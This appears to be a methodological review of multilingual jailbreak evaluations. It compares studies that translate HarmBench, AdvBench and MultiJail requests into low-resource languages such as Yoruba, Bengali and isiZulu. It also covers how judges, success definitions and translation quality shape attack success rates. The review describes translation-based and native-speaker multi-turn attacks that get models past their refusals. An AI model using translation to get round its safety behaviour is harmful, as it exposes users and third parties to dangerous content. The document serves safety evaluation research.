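Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of two attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately. The conditions were developed for comparing models and jailbreaks, but they also apply to comparing languages.

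A comparison between two languages is conceptually coherent if the requests ask for the same things, the model has the same settings and number of attempts, and success has the same definition. Comparing the translation attack in Nguyen's study with the plain English requests does not meet this condition, because the attack combines four attempts in four languages. Even a perfect judge would not correct for this difference. A test that counts invalid answers as successes is coherent only if it is meant to measure how often the model fails to refuse.

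A comparison of attack success rates between two languages is valid only if the translated requests still ask for something harmful and the judge's errors are small or similar in both languages. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and jailbreak, and a multilingual test should also report it separately for each language.

Defining success in a judge's instructions does not ensure that the judge applies that definition. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges on data in five languages and found that they mostly applied their own standard of safety when the instructions gave a different one.

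Judge errors alone probably don't explain the gap between Bengali and English. If Llama 3.1 8B's true HarmBench rate were 6% in Bengali, as in English, then by the error formula GPT-4o would have had to wrongly flag at least 51% of the harmless Bengali answers to produce the 54% that Atil and colleagues reported. Their native speakers would probably have noticed that many mistakes. The 2.5-point gap between Spanish and English is much less secure, because a false-alarm rate only 3 points higher in Spanish would be enough to produce it.

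## Seventy-nine languages, counting only requests refused in English

Most multilingual tests of chat models cover twenty languages or fewer. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It excludes every request that a model answered unsafely in English, so its rates measure only the unsafe answers that translation adds.

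Migone is a vice-president of Welo Data, which sells multilingual data for training AI models and belongs to the translation company Welocalize. Welo Data (2025) announced an earlier version of the research in November 2025 and now uses the results to advertise its services. It therefore has a commercial interest in finding that models are unsafe in less common languages.

Welo Data's advertising claims a larger effect than its research found. *Multilingual AI Infrastructure*, a page promoting its services, says unsafe answers are four to five times as common in low-resource languages as in English. According to the company's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an article about the earlier version, increases of that size occurred only "in some cases", in the two categories where models were safest in English (hate and self-harm). Over all categories, the rate rose by at most 25 percentage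 points, and by under 6 for some models with high rates everywhere. A fourfold increase is impossible for a model that already gives unsafe answers more than a quarter of the time in English, because the rate would exceed 100%.

For the earlier version, the article says, the company took harmful, controversial and harmless requests from five datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and MultiJail, and translated them with commercial software. People checked samples of the translations. An automated grader marked each answer safe or unsafe. The article reports that the grader agreed closely with experts but gives no figures by language, so grader errors could account for part of any gap between languages. The ten models gave more than 210,000 answers, or about 266 per model in each language. The article does not name the models or say which are open, and it gives no rate for any Llama or Qwen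 model.

### The rate among requests that were safe in English

Migone's measure, the bypass rate, is a conditional probability:

$$\text{bypass rate}(\ell)=P(\text{unsafe in }\ell\mid\text{safe in English})=\frac{\text{requests safe in English and unsafe in }\ell}{\text{requests safe in English}}$$

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 requests in English, and to the same 20 plus 8 others in Yoruba. Its ASR in Yoruba is 28%, but 20 of those 28 requests also succeeded in English. The bypass rate counts only the 80 requests the model refused in English, so it is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

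The models' mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Taken at face value, these are the chances that a model will answer unsafely when an attacker translates a request it answered safely in English.

The bypass rate can't be negative, so it can't show that a model gives harmful answers less often in another language than in English. Grok gave harmful answers to 22% of the MultiJail requests in English and 12% in Bengali. Its bypass rate in Bengali would still be above zero if any request that failed in English succeeded in Bengali.

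### A high bypass rate without any effect of language

A single safe answer in English does not prove that the model would answer that request safely every time. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving an unsafe answer to any request in any language. On average, 1,000 requests would give these results:

| | Safe in Swahili | Unsafe in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 490 | 210 |
| Unsafe in English | 210 | 90 |

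The bypass rate is 210 out of 700, or 30%, although the model is equally unsafe in both languages. Another 210 requests got unsafe responses in English but safe ones in the other language, and the bypass rate excludes them. The attack success rate is 30% in both languages, so comparing those rates correctly shows no gap.

Real models refuse some requests almost every time, which reduces the problem. If $p_i$ is the chance of an unsafe answer to request $i$, and it is the same in both languages, the expected bypass rate is

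$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the $p_i$ and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. When every request has a 30% chance, the variance is zero and the bypass rate is 30%. If half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time, the average is still 30% but the bypass rate falls to 17%. It reaches zero only if each request either always succeeds or never does.

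The size of this effect depends on how consistently a model answers the same request. If $\kappa$ is the agreement between repeated answers, chance alone produces a bypass rate of roughly $\mu(1-\kappa)$. In the Stanford tests on MultiJail, agreement between answers at different settings was between 0.48 and 0.76. At those levels of agreement, a model with an ASR of 30% in every language would have a bypass rate of 7% to 16%. Chance could therefore explain a substantial part of Migone's rates, but probably not all of them.

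The increases of up to 25 points in the earlier version are better evidence that the models behave differently outside English, because they don't depend on selecting requests by how the models answered in English. For the models whose rates rose by less than 6 points, a high bypass rate could be mostly due to chance.

### How repeated answers would help

Requiring several safe answers in English would remove requests that the model sometimes answers harmfully, but it would not solve the problem in the first example. About 28 of the 1,000 requests would get ten safe answers in a row, and each of those would still have a 30% chance of an unsafe answer in Swahili.

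A better method is to select requests using one English answer and then collect new English answers to the selected requests. The effect of language is the difference between two rates:

$$P(\text{unsafe in }\ell\mid\text{safe in English at first})-P(\text{unsafe in English on retest}\mid\text{safe in English at first})$$

In the example, both rates are 30%, so the difference is zero, as it should be. In a real test, researchers could also average the new answers to each request to find which requests the model refuses reliably.

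This method needs a temperature above 0, because at 0 the second rate would be zero even if the model was close to answering differently. Researchers could instead reword each request in English without changing its meaning. This would also be a fairer comparison, because translation always changes the wording as well as the language.

### Why nine of ten models change rank

Migone calculated the bypass rates under three schemes for conditioning on English safety. All three estimate the same quantity from the same answers, but nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the scheme.

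One possible reason is that conditioning gives each model a different set of requests. In an invented example, two models receive 100 openly harmful requests and 100 ambiguous ones. In English, both answer all the openly harmful requests safely. Model A also answers 20 of the ambiguous ones safely, while model B answers those 20 and 60 others safely.

After translation, B is safer than A on both kinds of request. Of the requests it answered safely in English, B gives unsafe answers to 15% of the openly harmful ones and 55% of the ambiguous ones. The figures for A are 20% and 60%. The table shows the bypass rates under three reasonable schemes, which are not necessarily the ones Migone used. The table assumes that B's rate is also 55% on the 20 ambiguous requests it shares with A.

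| Scheme | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own English-safe requests | 32/120 = 27% | 59/180 = 33% | A |
| Only requests both models answered safely in English | 32/120 = 27% | 26/120 = 22% | B |
| Each model's own requests, with both kinds weighted equally | 40% | 35% | B |

B looks worse under the first scheme because it was safer in English, which left more ambiguous requests in its test. The second scheme tests both models on the same requests but discards most of the ambiguous ones, and each additional model can shrink the shared set. The third keeps more requests, but B's rate for ambiguous requests is based on 80 requests and A's on only 20, which may be the easiest to refuse.

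A change of rank can also reflect only a small difference in bypass rate. If ten models span 22.5 points, as the reported range suggests, neighbouring models are 2.5 points apart on average. The safest and least safe models may still be easy to tell apart, but the ranking is a poor basis for choosing between two models with similar rates.

### Language families and failed translations

Migone found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same across models. In the earlier version, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families (the latter includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu) than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If 30% of answers in those Indo-European languages were unsafe, the rate in the other two families would be 41% to 45%. A language's usual word order made no meaningful difference.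 Welo Data suggests that the differences between families reflect how much training data each has.

Poor translation could produce the same pattern. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared Google Translate with NLLB, a translation model from Meta, and found that both generally scored higher in languages with more text in a large web collection. So languages that chat models have had little training in also tend to get worse translations.

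Migone acknowledges that the shared ordering of language families is confounded with "translation degeneracy", in which translations break down, for example by repeating a phrase or leaving much of the text in English. The ordering therefore can't show whether models are less safe in Niger-Congo languages or whether translations into those languages fail more often. This weakens Welo Data's claim, in a January 2026 press release, that the link with language family makes the gap "systematic, not incidental".

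The differences between models in this ordering remained significant under all of Migone's controls. Bad translations alone can't easily explain these differences, because all the models received the same translations. But some models may be better than others at guessing what a garbled request means, so translation could still contribute.

Failed translations are also easier to detect than wrong ones. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), which translates seven English datasets into 11 languages, reports failed translations instead of silently dropping them. It warns that automatic checks can't establish whether a translation keeps the original meaning. A fluent translation that changes the subject of a request could pass every check.

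### How a bad translation changes the rate

A bad translation can raise or lower the measured ASR, depending partly on what counts as a success. Suppose that, with good translations, a model refuses 80 of 100 requests and gives harmful answers to 20. If bad translations turn 30 of the requests, spread proportionally across both groups, into harmless questions, the model answers those 30. It still gives harmful answers to 14 of the other 70 and refuses 56.

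The attack success rate rises from 20% to 44% if every answer other than a refusal counts as a success, and falls to 14% if only harmful compliance counts. These figures would be the same if the 30 translations were gibberish and so were the model's replies.

A mistranslation can also increase real harmful compliance if it softens the wording enough to avoid a refusal but leaves the request clear enough to answer. It can reduce it by making the request sound worse than the original or by breaking a jailbreak that depends on exact wording. Koyejo (2026) reports in the Stanford study *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that severe mistranslations produced some of the largest differences between languages in MultiJail.

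The bypass rate is especially sensitive to translation errors that make a request easier to answer. If a model always refuses a request in English, a faulty translation can raise the rate by turning that refusal into an unsafe answer. Errors that turn an unsafe English answer into a safe one do not offset this increase, because the rate counts only requests refused in English.

Poor comprehension of a language can lower a model's ASR, just as a bad translation can. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o mini's ASR rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Llama 3.1 8B's was 23 points lower in Yoruba than in English and Qwen3 32B's was 12 points lower. The study attributes both lower rates to poor comprehension of Yoruba rather than stronger safety.

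### Human attackers in four African languages

To compare machine-translated attacks with attacks by native speakers, Marx and Dunaiski used Google Translate to translate requests from MultiJail into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa, along with conversations that had already succeeded as jailbreaks in English. They then translated these versions back into English and compared them with the originals.

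They kept only translations that scored more than one standard deviation above their language's average on each of three similarity measures, which left 47 requests and 55 conversations. Because the thresholds depended on each language's average, a translation could count as "high quality" with a lower score in some languages than in others. On BLEU, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1, the thresholds for Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa were between 0.60 and 0.64, while the average Afrikaans translation scored 0.67.

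On direct requests, only one of the seven models, DeepSeek V3, had an ASR above 10% in any language. Its highest rates were 17% in isiZulu and 13% in Swahili. Language affected how often answers were irrelevant or nonsensical, but had no significant effect on how often they were harmful. The ASRs are well below Migone's bypass rates. This may be partly because Marx and Dunaiski removed most of the weaker translations, but the two studies also used different models, requests and judges.

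Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone has become less effective since 2023, but the comparison they make with earlier results is not evidence of a decline. They compare their results with the 83% ASR that Deng and colleagues reported for ChatGPT in Swahili, which appears to come from a test with an English jailbreak attached. On direct requests, ChatGPT's ASR in Swahili was only 8%.

The conversations succeeded much more often. In the automated test, the researchers sent seven models the translated messages in a fixed order. In the human test, native speakers corrected the first message, then adapted the conversation to the model's replies, for up to ten messages. The table gives the ASR in percent.

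| Language | Average BLEU | Automated | Human | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 72.7 | 88.1 | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 0.67 | 69.4 | 89.4 | 20.0 |
| Swahili | 0.52 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 1.0 |
| isiZulu | 0.50 | 49.1 | 61.7 | 12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 0.48 | 45.7 | 58.0 | 12.3 |

Human attackers raised the overall average attack success rate from 59.8% to 75.8%, and Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. But both averages include English, where the rate rose by 15.3 points without any translation. The average for the four African languages, weighted equally, rose less than the English rate, from 56.6% to 68.1%. The largest rise was in Afrikaans, which had the best machine translations and so should have gained least from better ones.

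The change from 59.8% to 75.8% also overstates the increase, because the first figure weights each language equally and the second does not. With equal weighting, the human rates average 72.1%.

The human attackers adapted to the model's replies and judged their own success. They also attacked only three of the seven models, which did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, generally the most resistant. Leaving Claude out of the automated English test would by itself raise the attack success rate there from 72.7% to 76.1%.

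Success rates also depended on the attackers' skill, ranging from 29% to 79% among individual isiZulu speakers and from 37% to 74% among isiXhosa speakers. Only one person tested Swahili, so its small increase is weak evidence about the language.

Marx and Dunaiski also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and success in the automated test. The correlations are so high that they were probably calculated from averages for the four languages, and with only four points a correlation must exceed 0.95 to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. The two languages with the worst translations, isiZulu and isiXhosa, also have the least text on the web, so the models may just be worse at them.

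Translation quality may still matter, since isiZulu and isiXhosa had both lower attack success rates and more irrelevant and nonsensical answers in the automated test. To isolate the effect of translation, native speakers would need to correct every message in advance. Researchers would need to send both versions to the same models in the same fixed order and score the answers with the same judge.

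## One model, four studies: why the numbers for Llama 3.1 8B disagree

At least four studies have sent translated requests from HarmBench or AdvBench to Llama 3.1 8B, and their results for the same language can differ widely. In Yoruba, the attack success rate is 2% in one study and 100% in another. All four studies tested the same released model, so the differences must come from how they tested it.

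### A small test in six languages

The 2% comes from *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026). Gaikwad ran the whole test on a laptop in about two hours, using 100 random HarmBench requests translated into five languages with Meta's NLLB. Half the requests were standard, a quarter were contextual (they came with a background text), and a quarter asked for copyrighted text. Gaikwad dropped the copyright results because they measured ability: the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small classifier from Meta, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

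| | English | Hindi | Swahili | Bengali | Yoruba | Tagalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 50 requests (%) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% interval, standard | 0–7.1 | 1.1–13.5 | 1.1–13.5 | 3.2–18.8 | 0.4–10.5 | 1.1–13.5 |
| Contextual, 25 requests (%) | 0 | 20 | 24 | 16 | 24 | 12 |
| 95% interval, contextual | 0–13.3 | 8.9–39.1 | 11.5–43.4 | 6.4–34.7 | 11.5–43.4 | 4.2–30.0 |

Gaikwad counted no unsafe answers out of 75 in English and 35 out of 375 in the other five languages, combining standard and contextual requests. If language made no difference, a split this uneven would have a probability of 0.0013 (one-sided Fisher exact test). Most of this evidence comes from the contextual requests. For the standard requests alone, the counts are 0 out of 50 in English and 11 out of 250 in the other languages, and the same test gives a probability of 0.13.

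The test also treats five translations of one request as independent. Comparing each request with its own translation avoids this. Eight requests succeeded in Swahili but not in English, and none did the reverse. A split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 128 times. On the standard requests, no language has more than four such cases, which is too few to be significant.

Gaikwad considers these low rates consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training since the Brown team reported 79% for GPT-4 in 2023. But Meta released Llama 3.1 8B only nine months after the Brown paper, and the 79% combines attempts in four languages. Other researchers have also measured far higher rates on this model.

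### The four sets of results

The largest of the four tests comes from *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), which replaced the harmful words in each standard HarmBench request with labelled gaps. Gemma 4 31B then translated and reworded these templates and filled in the gaps. The resulting dataset, MSafeTemp, has up to 15 versions of each request in each of 60 languages.

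The table gives the rates for direct requests, in percent, and the main features of each test. A dash means that the team did not test that language or did not give a rate for it in its text.

| | Gaikwad | Atil and colleagues | Ifebi and colleagues | Neuwinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 6 | about 8 (average of five high-resource languages) | 9.9 |
| Hindi | 4 | – | 15 | 20.7 |
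| Swahili | 4 | 45 | – | 16.8 |
| Bengali | 8 | 54 | – | 30.8 |
| Yoruba | 2 | – | 100 | 20.4 |
| Average | 3.7 (6 languages) | 30.0 (10 languages) | – | 15.9 (60 languages) |
| Requests | 50 standard HarmBench | 200 standard HarmBench | 385 AdvBench | Versions of 200 standard HarmBench |
| Translator | NLLB | Not given in the set-up | Google Translate | Gemma 4 31B |
| Success | Unsafe label | Unsafe content or a direct response | Anything but a refusal | Harmful content |
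| Judge | Llama Guard 3 1B | GPT-4o | WildGuard, on English translations | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B |
| Answer limit | Not stated | Not given in the set-up | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Invalid answers | No separate label | Kept in the total as failures | Garbled ones removed, off-topic ones count as successes | Garbled ones removed, off-topic ones count as failures |

### What sampling error can explain

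Chance could explain much of the difference in English. The 95% interval runs from 0% to 7.1% for Gaikwad, from about 3.5% to 10% for Atil and colleagues, and from 7.3% to 12.7% for Neuwinger and colleagues. Only the Gaikwad and Neuwinger intervals don't overlap, and the gap between them is 0.2 percentage points.

Chance cannot explain the differences in Bengali and Swahili. Gaikwad's 50 standard requests are a random draw from the 200 that Atil and colleagues used. At their success rates, about 27 of the 50 should succeed in Bengali, give or take three, but Gaikwad found four. In Swahili, 22 or 23 should succeed, but Gaikwad found two. The MSafeTemp rates are also above Gaikwad's intervals in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali and Yoruba, and only the Tagalog rate (8.9%) falls inside.

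### Requests and translations

Three of the studies used the standard HarmBench requests, so the choice of requests can't explain why the attack success rate in Bengali ranges from 8% to 54%. It probably doesn't explain the 100% rate in Yoruba either, because Atil and colleagues found lower average rates on AdvBench than on HarmBench.

Other prompt lists do change the results a great deal. With the same judge, Neuwinger and colleagues measured an average of 15.9% on their HarmBench versions but only 3.3% on MultiJail's nine non-English languages. On a third set, built from 500 prompts that nearly all use jailbreaks, the language gap disappeared, with Llama 3.1 8B's rate at 10.7% in English and 10.5% on average over 44 languages.

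Poor translation could lower Gaikwad's attack success rates by making requests harmless. For this alone to bring Bengali down from 54% to 8%, NLLB would have had to spoil about six in seven of the requests that would otherwise have succeeded. Gaikwad tested for bad translations by keeping only requests for which two translators produced similar text. This changed no language's rate by more than 2.4 points. But the similarity threshold was low, and two translators can make the same mistake.

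### What counts as a success

Ifebi and colleagues define success more broadly, which probably accounts for most of the difference between 100% and 20% in Yoruba. Both figures could be right if Llama 3.1 8B almost never refuses in Yoruba but gives harmful help only a fifth of the time. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested harmless versions of the requests, and the model refused none of them in Yoruba, which fits with it rarely refusing anything in that language.

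In Hindi, which Meta supports, the two rates are only 6 points apart. Invalid answers would produce this pattern, because they should be much more common in Yoruba than in Hindi. The Swahili results for Qwen2.5 7B also fit this explanation. On AdvBench requests, its rate is 96% under Ifebi and colleagues' definition and 36% under Atil and colleagues' definition.

Different definitions of a successful attack may also help explain why Atil and colleagues report higher rates than Neuwinger and colleagues in most languages. Atil and colleagues' instructions allow their judge, GPT-4o, to count direct but useless answers as successes, and these should be more common in languages that Llama writes badly. The difference is indeed largest in Swahili (28 points) and Bengali (23 points). In English and Spanish, Neuwinger and colleagues' MSafeTemp rates are about 4 points higher. Differences between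 languages in judge errors or translation quality could produce the same pattern. The treatment of garbled answers can't, because removing them raises the MSafeTemp rates and narrows the difference.

### Judges and answer length

If GPT-4o's 54% in Bengali were correct, Llama Guard 3 1B would have had to miss about 85% of the unsafe answers to report 8%. To report even the top of Gaikwad's interval, it would have had to miss about two thirds. Gaikwad acknowledges that the test has no check on the classifier, and that no Yoruba speaker verified the six answers behind the 24% for contextual requests.

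A comparison of judges by Neuwinger and colleagues shows that a judge can miss many successful attacks. In a sample of answers from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, their main judge labelled 1,134 answers to harmful requests as successful attacks. Llama Guard 4 12B, a larger and newer relative of Gaikwad's judge, agreed on only 542. It also flagged about a tenth of the answers that the main judge had passed, so its overall attack success rates would not necessarily be lower. Agreement between the two judges (Cohen's kappa) fell from 0.53 in English to 0.31 in low-resource languages.

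The choice of judge also changed the size of the language gap. For Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, the average attack success rate in other languages was 5.7 points above English according to the main judge, 8.8 according to Llama Guard 4 and 10.5 according to Llama 3.3 70B. On the jailbreak-style prompts, the gaps were −0.2, −2.8 and +4.0 points, in the same order.

Lee and colleagues and Neuwinger and colleagues both tested Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail, which has a fixed set of human translations. Lee and colleagues found that the model's attack success rate was 17.4 points higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In Neuwinger and colleagues' results, the difference was less than 3 points. The requests and translations were the same, so the disagreement probably comes from the judge, the definition of success and the settings.

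Answer length is a weaker explanation for most of the differences. A longer answer has more room for harmful content, but Neuwinger and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and still found lower rates than Ifebi and colleagues found in Yoruba with a limit of 512. Length may matter for Gaikwad's results. The laptop produced 600 answers in about two hours, or one every 12 seconds, including translation and judging, so the answers were probably short, and some may have stopped before reaching the harmful details.

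Gaikwad's test differs from that of Atil and colleagues in its judge and definition of success, and probably in its translator and answer length. How much each difference contributes to the disagreement can't be worked out from the published rates. Having GPT-4o judge Gaikwad's 300 answers to the standard requests, with the instructions that Atil and colleagues used, would at least separate the effect of judging from the rest.

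### Where the results agree

On direct requests, all four studies found higher attack success rates outside English or outside the high-resource languages. In Atil and colleagues' HarmBench results, all nine other languages have higher rates than English. In Neuwinger and colleagues' results, 47 of 59 do. Eleven have lower rates, including Irish, which has the lowest (4.6%) despite having much less training text than English.

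These two studies also partly agree on which languages are weakest. Of the nine languages in both, Bengali, Turkish, Korean and Swahili have the four highest rates in each study. If the two orders were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. The rank correlation over all nine is 0.75. Gaikwad's standard results have too few unsafe answers to rank the languages, with only one to four in each language other than English. Ifebi and colleagues report a rate 85 points higher for Yoruba than for Hindi, but the two are level in the MSafeTemp results.

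Two of the studies also tested Qwen2.5 7B, and in both its average attack success rate was lower than Llama 3.1 8B's. In the HarmBench results of Atil and colleagues, Qwen averaged 22.8% and Llama 30.0%. In the lowest-resource languages tested by Ifebi and colleagues, Qwen averaged about 55% and Llama about 80%. Invalid answers lower the rates in one study and mostly raise them in the other, so they are unlikely to explain Qwen's lower averages in both.

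That advantage is less certain for harmful compliance in low-resource languages. In Atil and colleagues' AdvBench results, Qwen averages 38% across Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, and Llama averages 40%. Neuwinger and colleagues found a much larger difference, 3.6% against 15.8%, but they tested a later generation of Qwen, Qwen3.5 9B.

### A test with comparable numbers

To produce comparable numbers, teams would need to send the same requests in every language, with the same settings. Native speakers would check that each translation still makes the same harmful request. Testing several wordings of each request would also help. When Neuwinger and colleagues filled the gaps in a template in different ways, 15% of the templates worked against Llama 3.3 70B with some fillings and failed with others. Only 0.4% worked with every filling.

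Teams should also collect several answers to each request, at a temperature above 0. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance between requests in their chance of success, and $v$ the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a request's chance of success. With $n$ requests and $K$ answers to each, the standard error of the ASR is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+v/K}{n}}$$

Suppose that half of 200 requests never succeed and the other half each succeed 60% of the time. The variance between requests, $\sigma^2$, is then 0.09, and the average variance within a request, $v$, is 0.12. The standard error of the success rate is 3.2 percentage points with one answer per request and 2.3 with ten. Using 400 requests with one answer each would also give 2.3. More answers to the original 200 requests could never bring it below 2.1, whereas adding similar requests would keep reducing it. Repeated answers help more when comparing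 two languages on the same requests, because much of the variation between requests then cancels out.

For each language, the results should give the numbers of refusals, harmful answers and invalid answers, along with the judge's error rates against native speakers' labels. They should also include harmless twins, worded almost like the harmful requests. The MSafeTemp results for Llama 3.1 8B show what twins can add:

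| Language | Harmful answers to harmful requests (%) | Refusals of harmless twins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| Bengali | 30.8 | 0.3 |
| Tagalog | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Irish | 4.6 | 0.0 |

The model's low ASR in Tagalog may partly reflect a tendency to refuse too much. In Irish, it refused none of the harmless twins, so its low ASR there may instead come from poor answers. To confirm this, a judge would have to mark whether its answers to the twins were useful. Some of the twins may also not be harmless. In a check covering 11 languages, expert raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels and 91% of the harmful ones.

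*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, covers some of the same requirements. It focuses more narrowly on help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Requirement | Position in the brief |
|---|---|
| Same requests in every language | Favours requests written by native speakers for each language and culture |
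| Checked translations | Warns against relying only on machine-translated English benchmarks |
| Repeated answers | No mention |
| Three kinds of answer | Asks evaluators to distinguish real help to an attacker from weakened safety training |
| Judge validated in each language | Asks for this, and for reports of disagreement between raters |
| Harmless twins | No mention |

The brief also recommends reporting results by language, type of harm and method of attack instead of as one overall score. For these severe risks, it recommends measuring how much a model adds to what a user could already do. None of the four studies measures this, and a count of non-refusals is an especially poor proxy for it.

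The main conflict is over which requests to use. Locally written requests can cover harms that have no English equivalent, but if they differ between languages, a difference in ASR may come from the requests rather than the language. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends keeping sensitive test items private and replacing them regularly, which makes it harder for other teams to repeat a test. One solution is to compare languages on a shared set of translated requests and report results on locally written requests separately.

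Adapting requests to a local setting does not always raise attack success rates. When Neuwinger and colleagues put local groups, places and institutions into their requests, Llama 3.1 8B's average rate fell from 15.8% to 13.1%. Gaikwad, however, argues that rates from machine-translated requests are a lower bound, citing evidence that safety classifiers do worse on text adapted to African languages.
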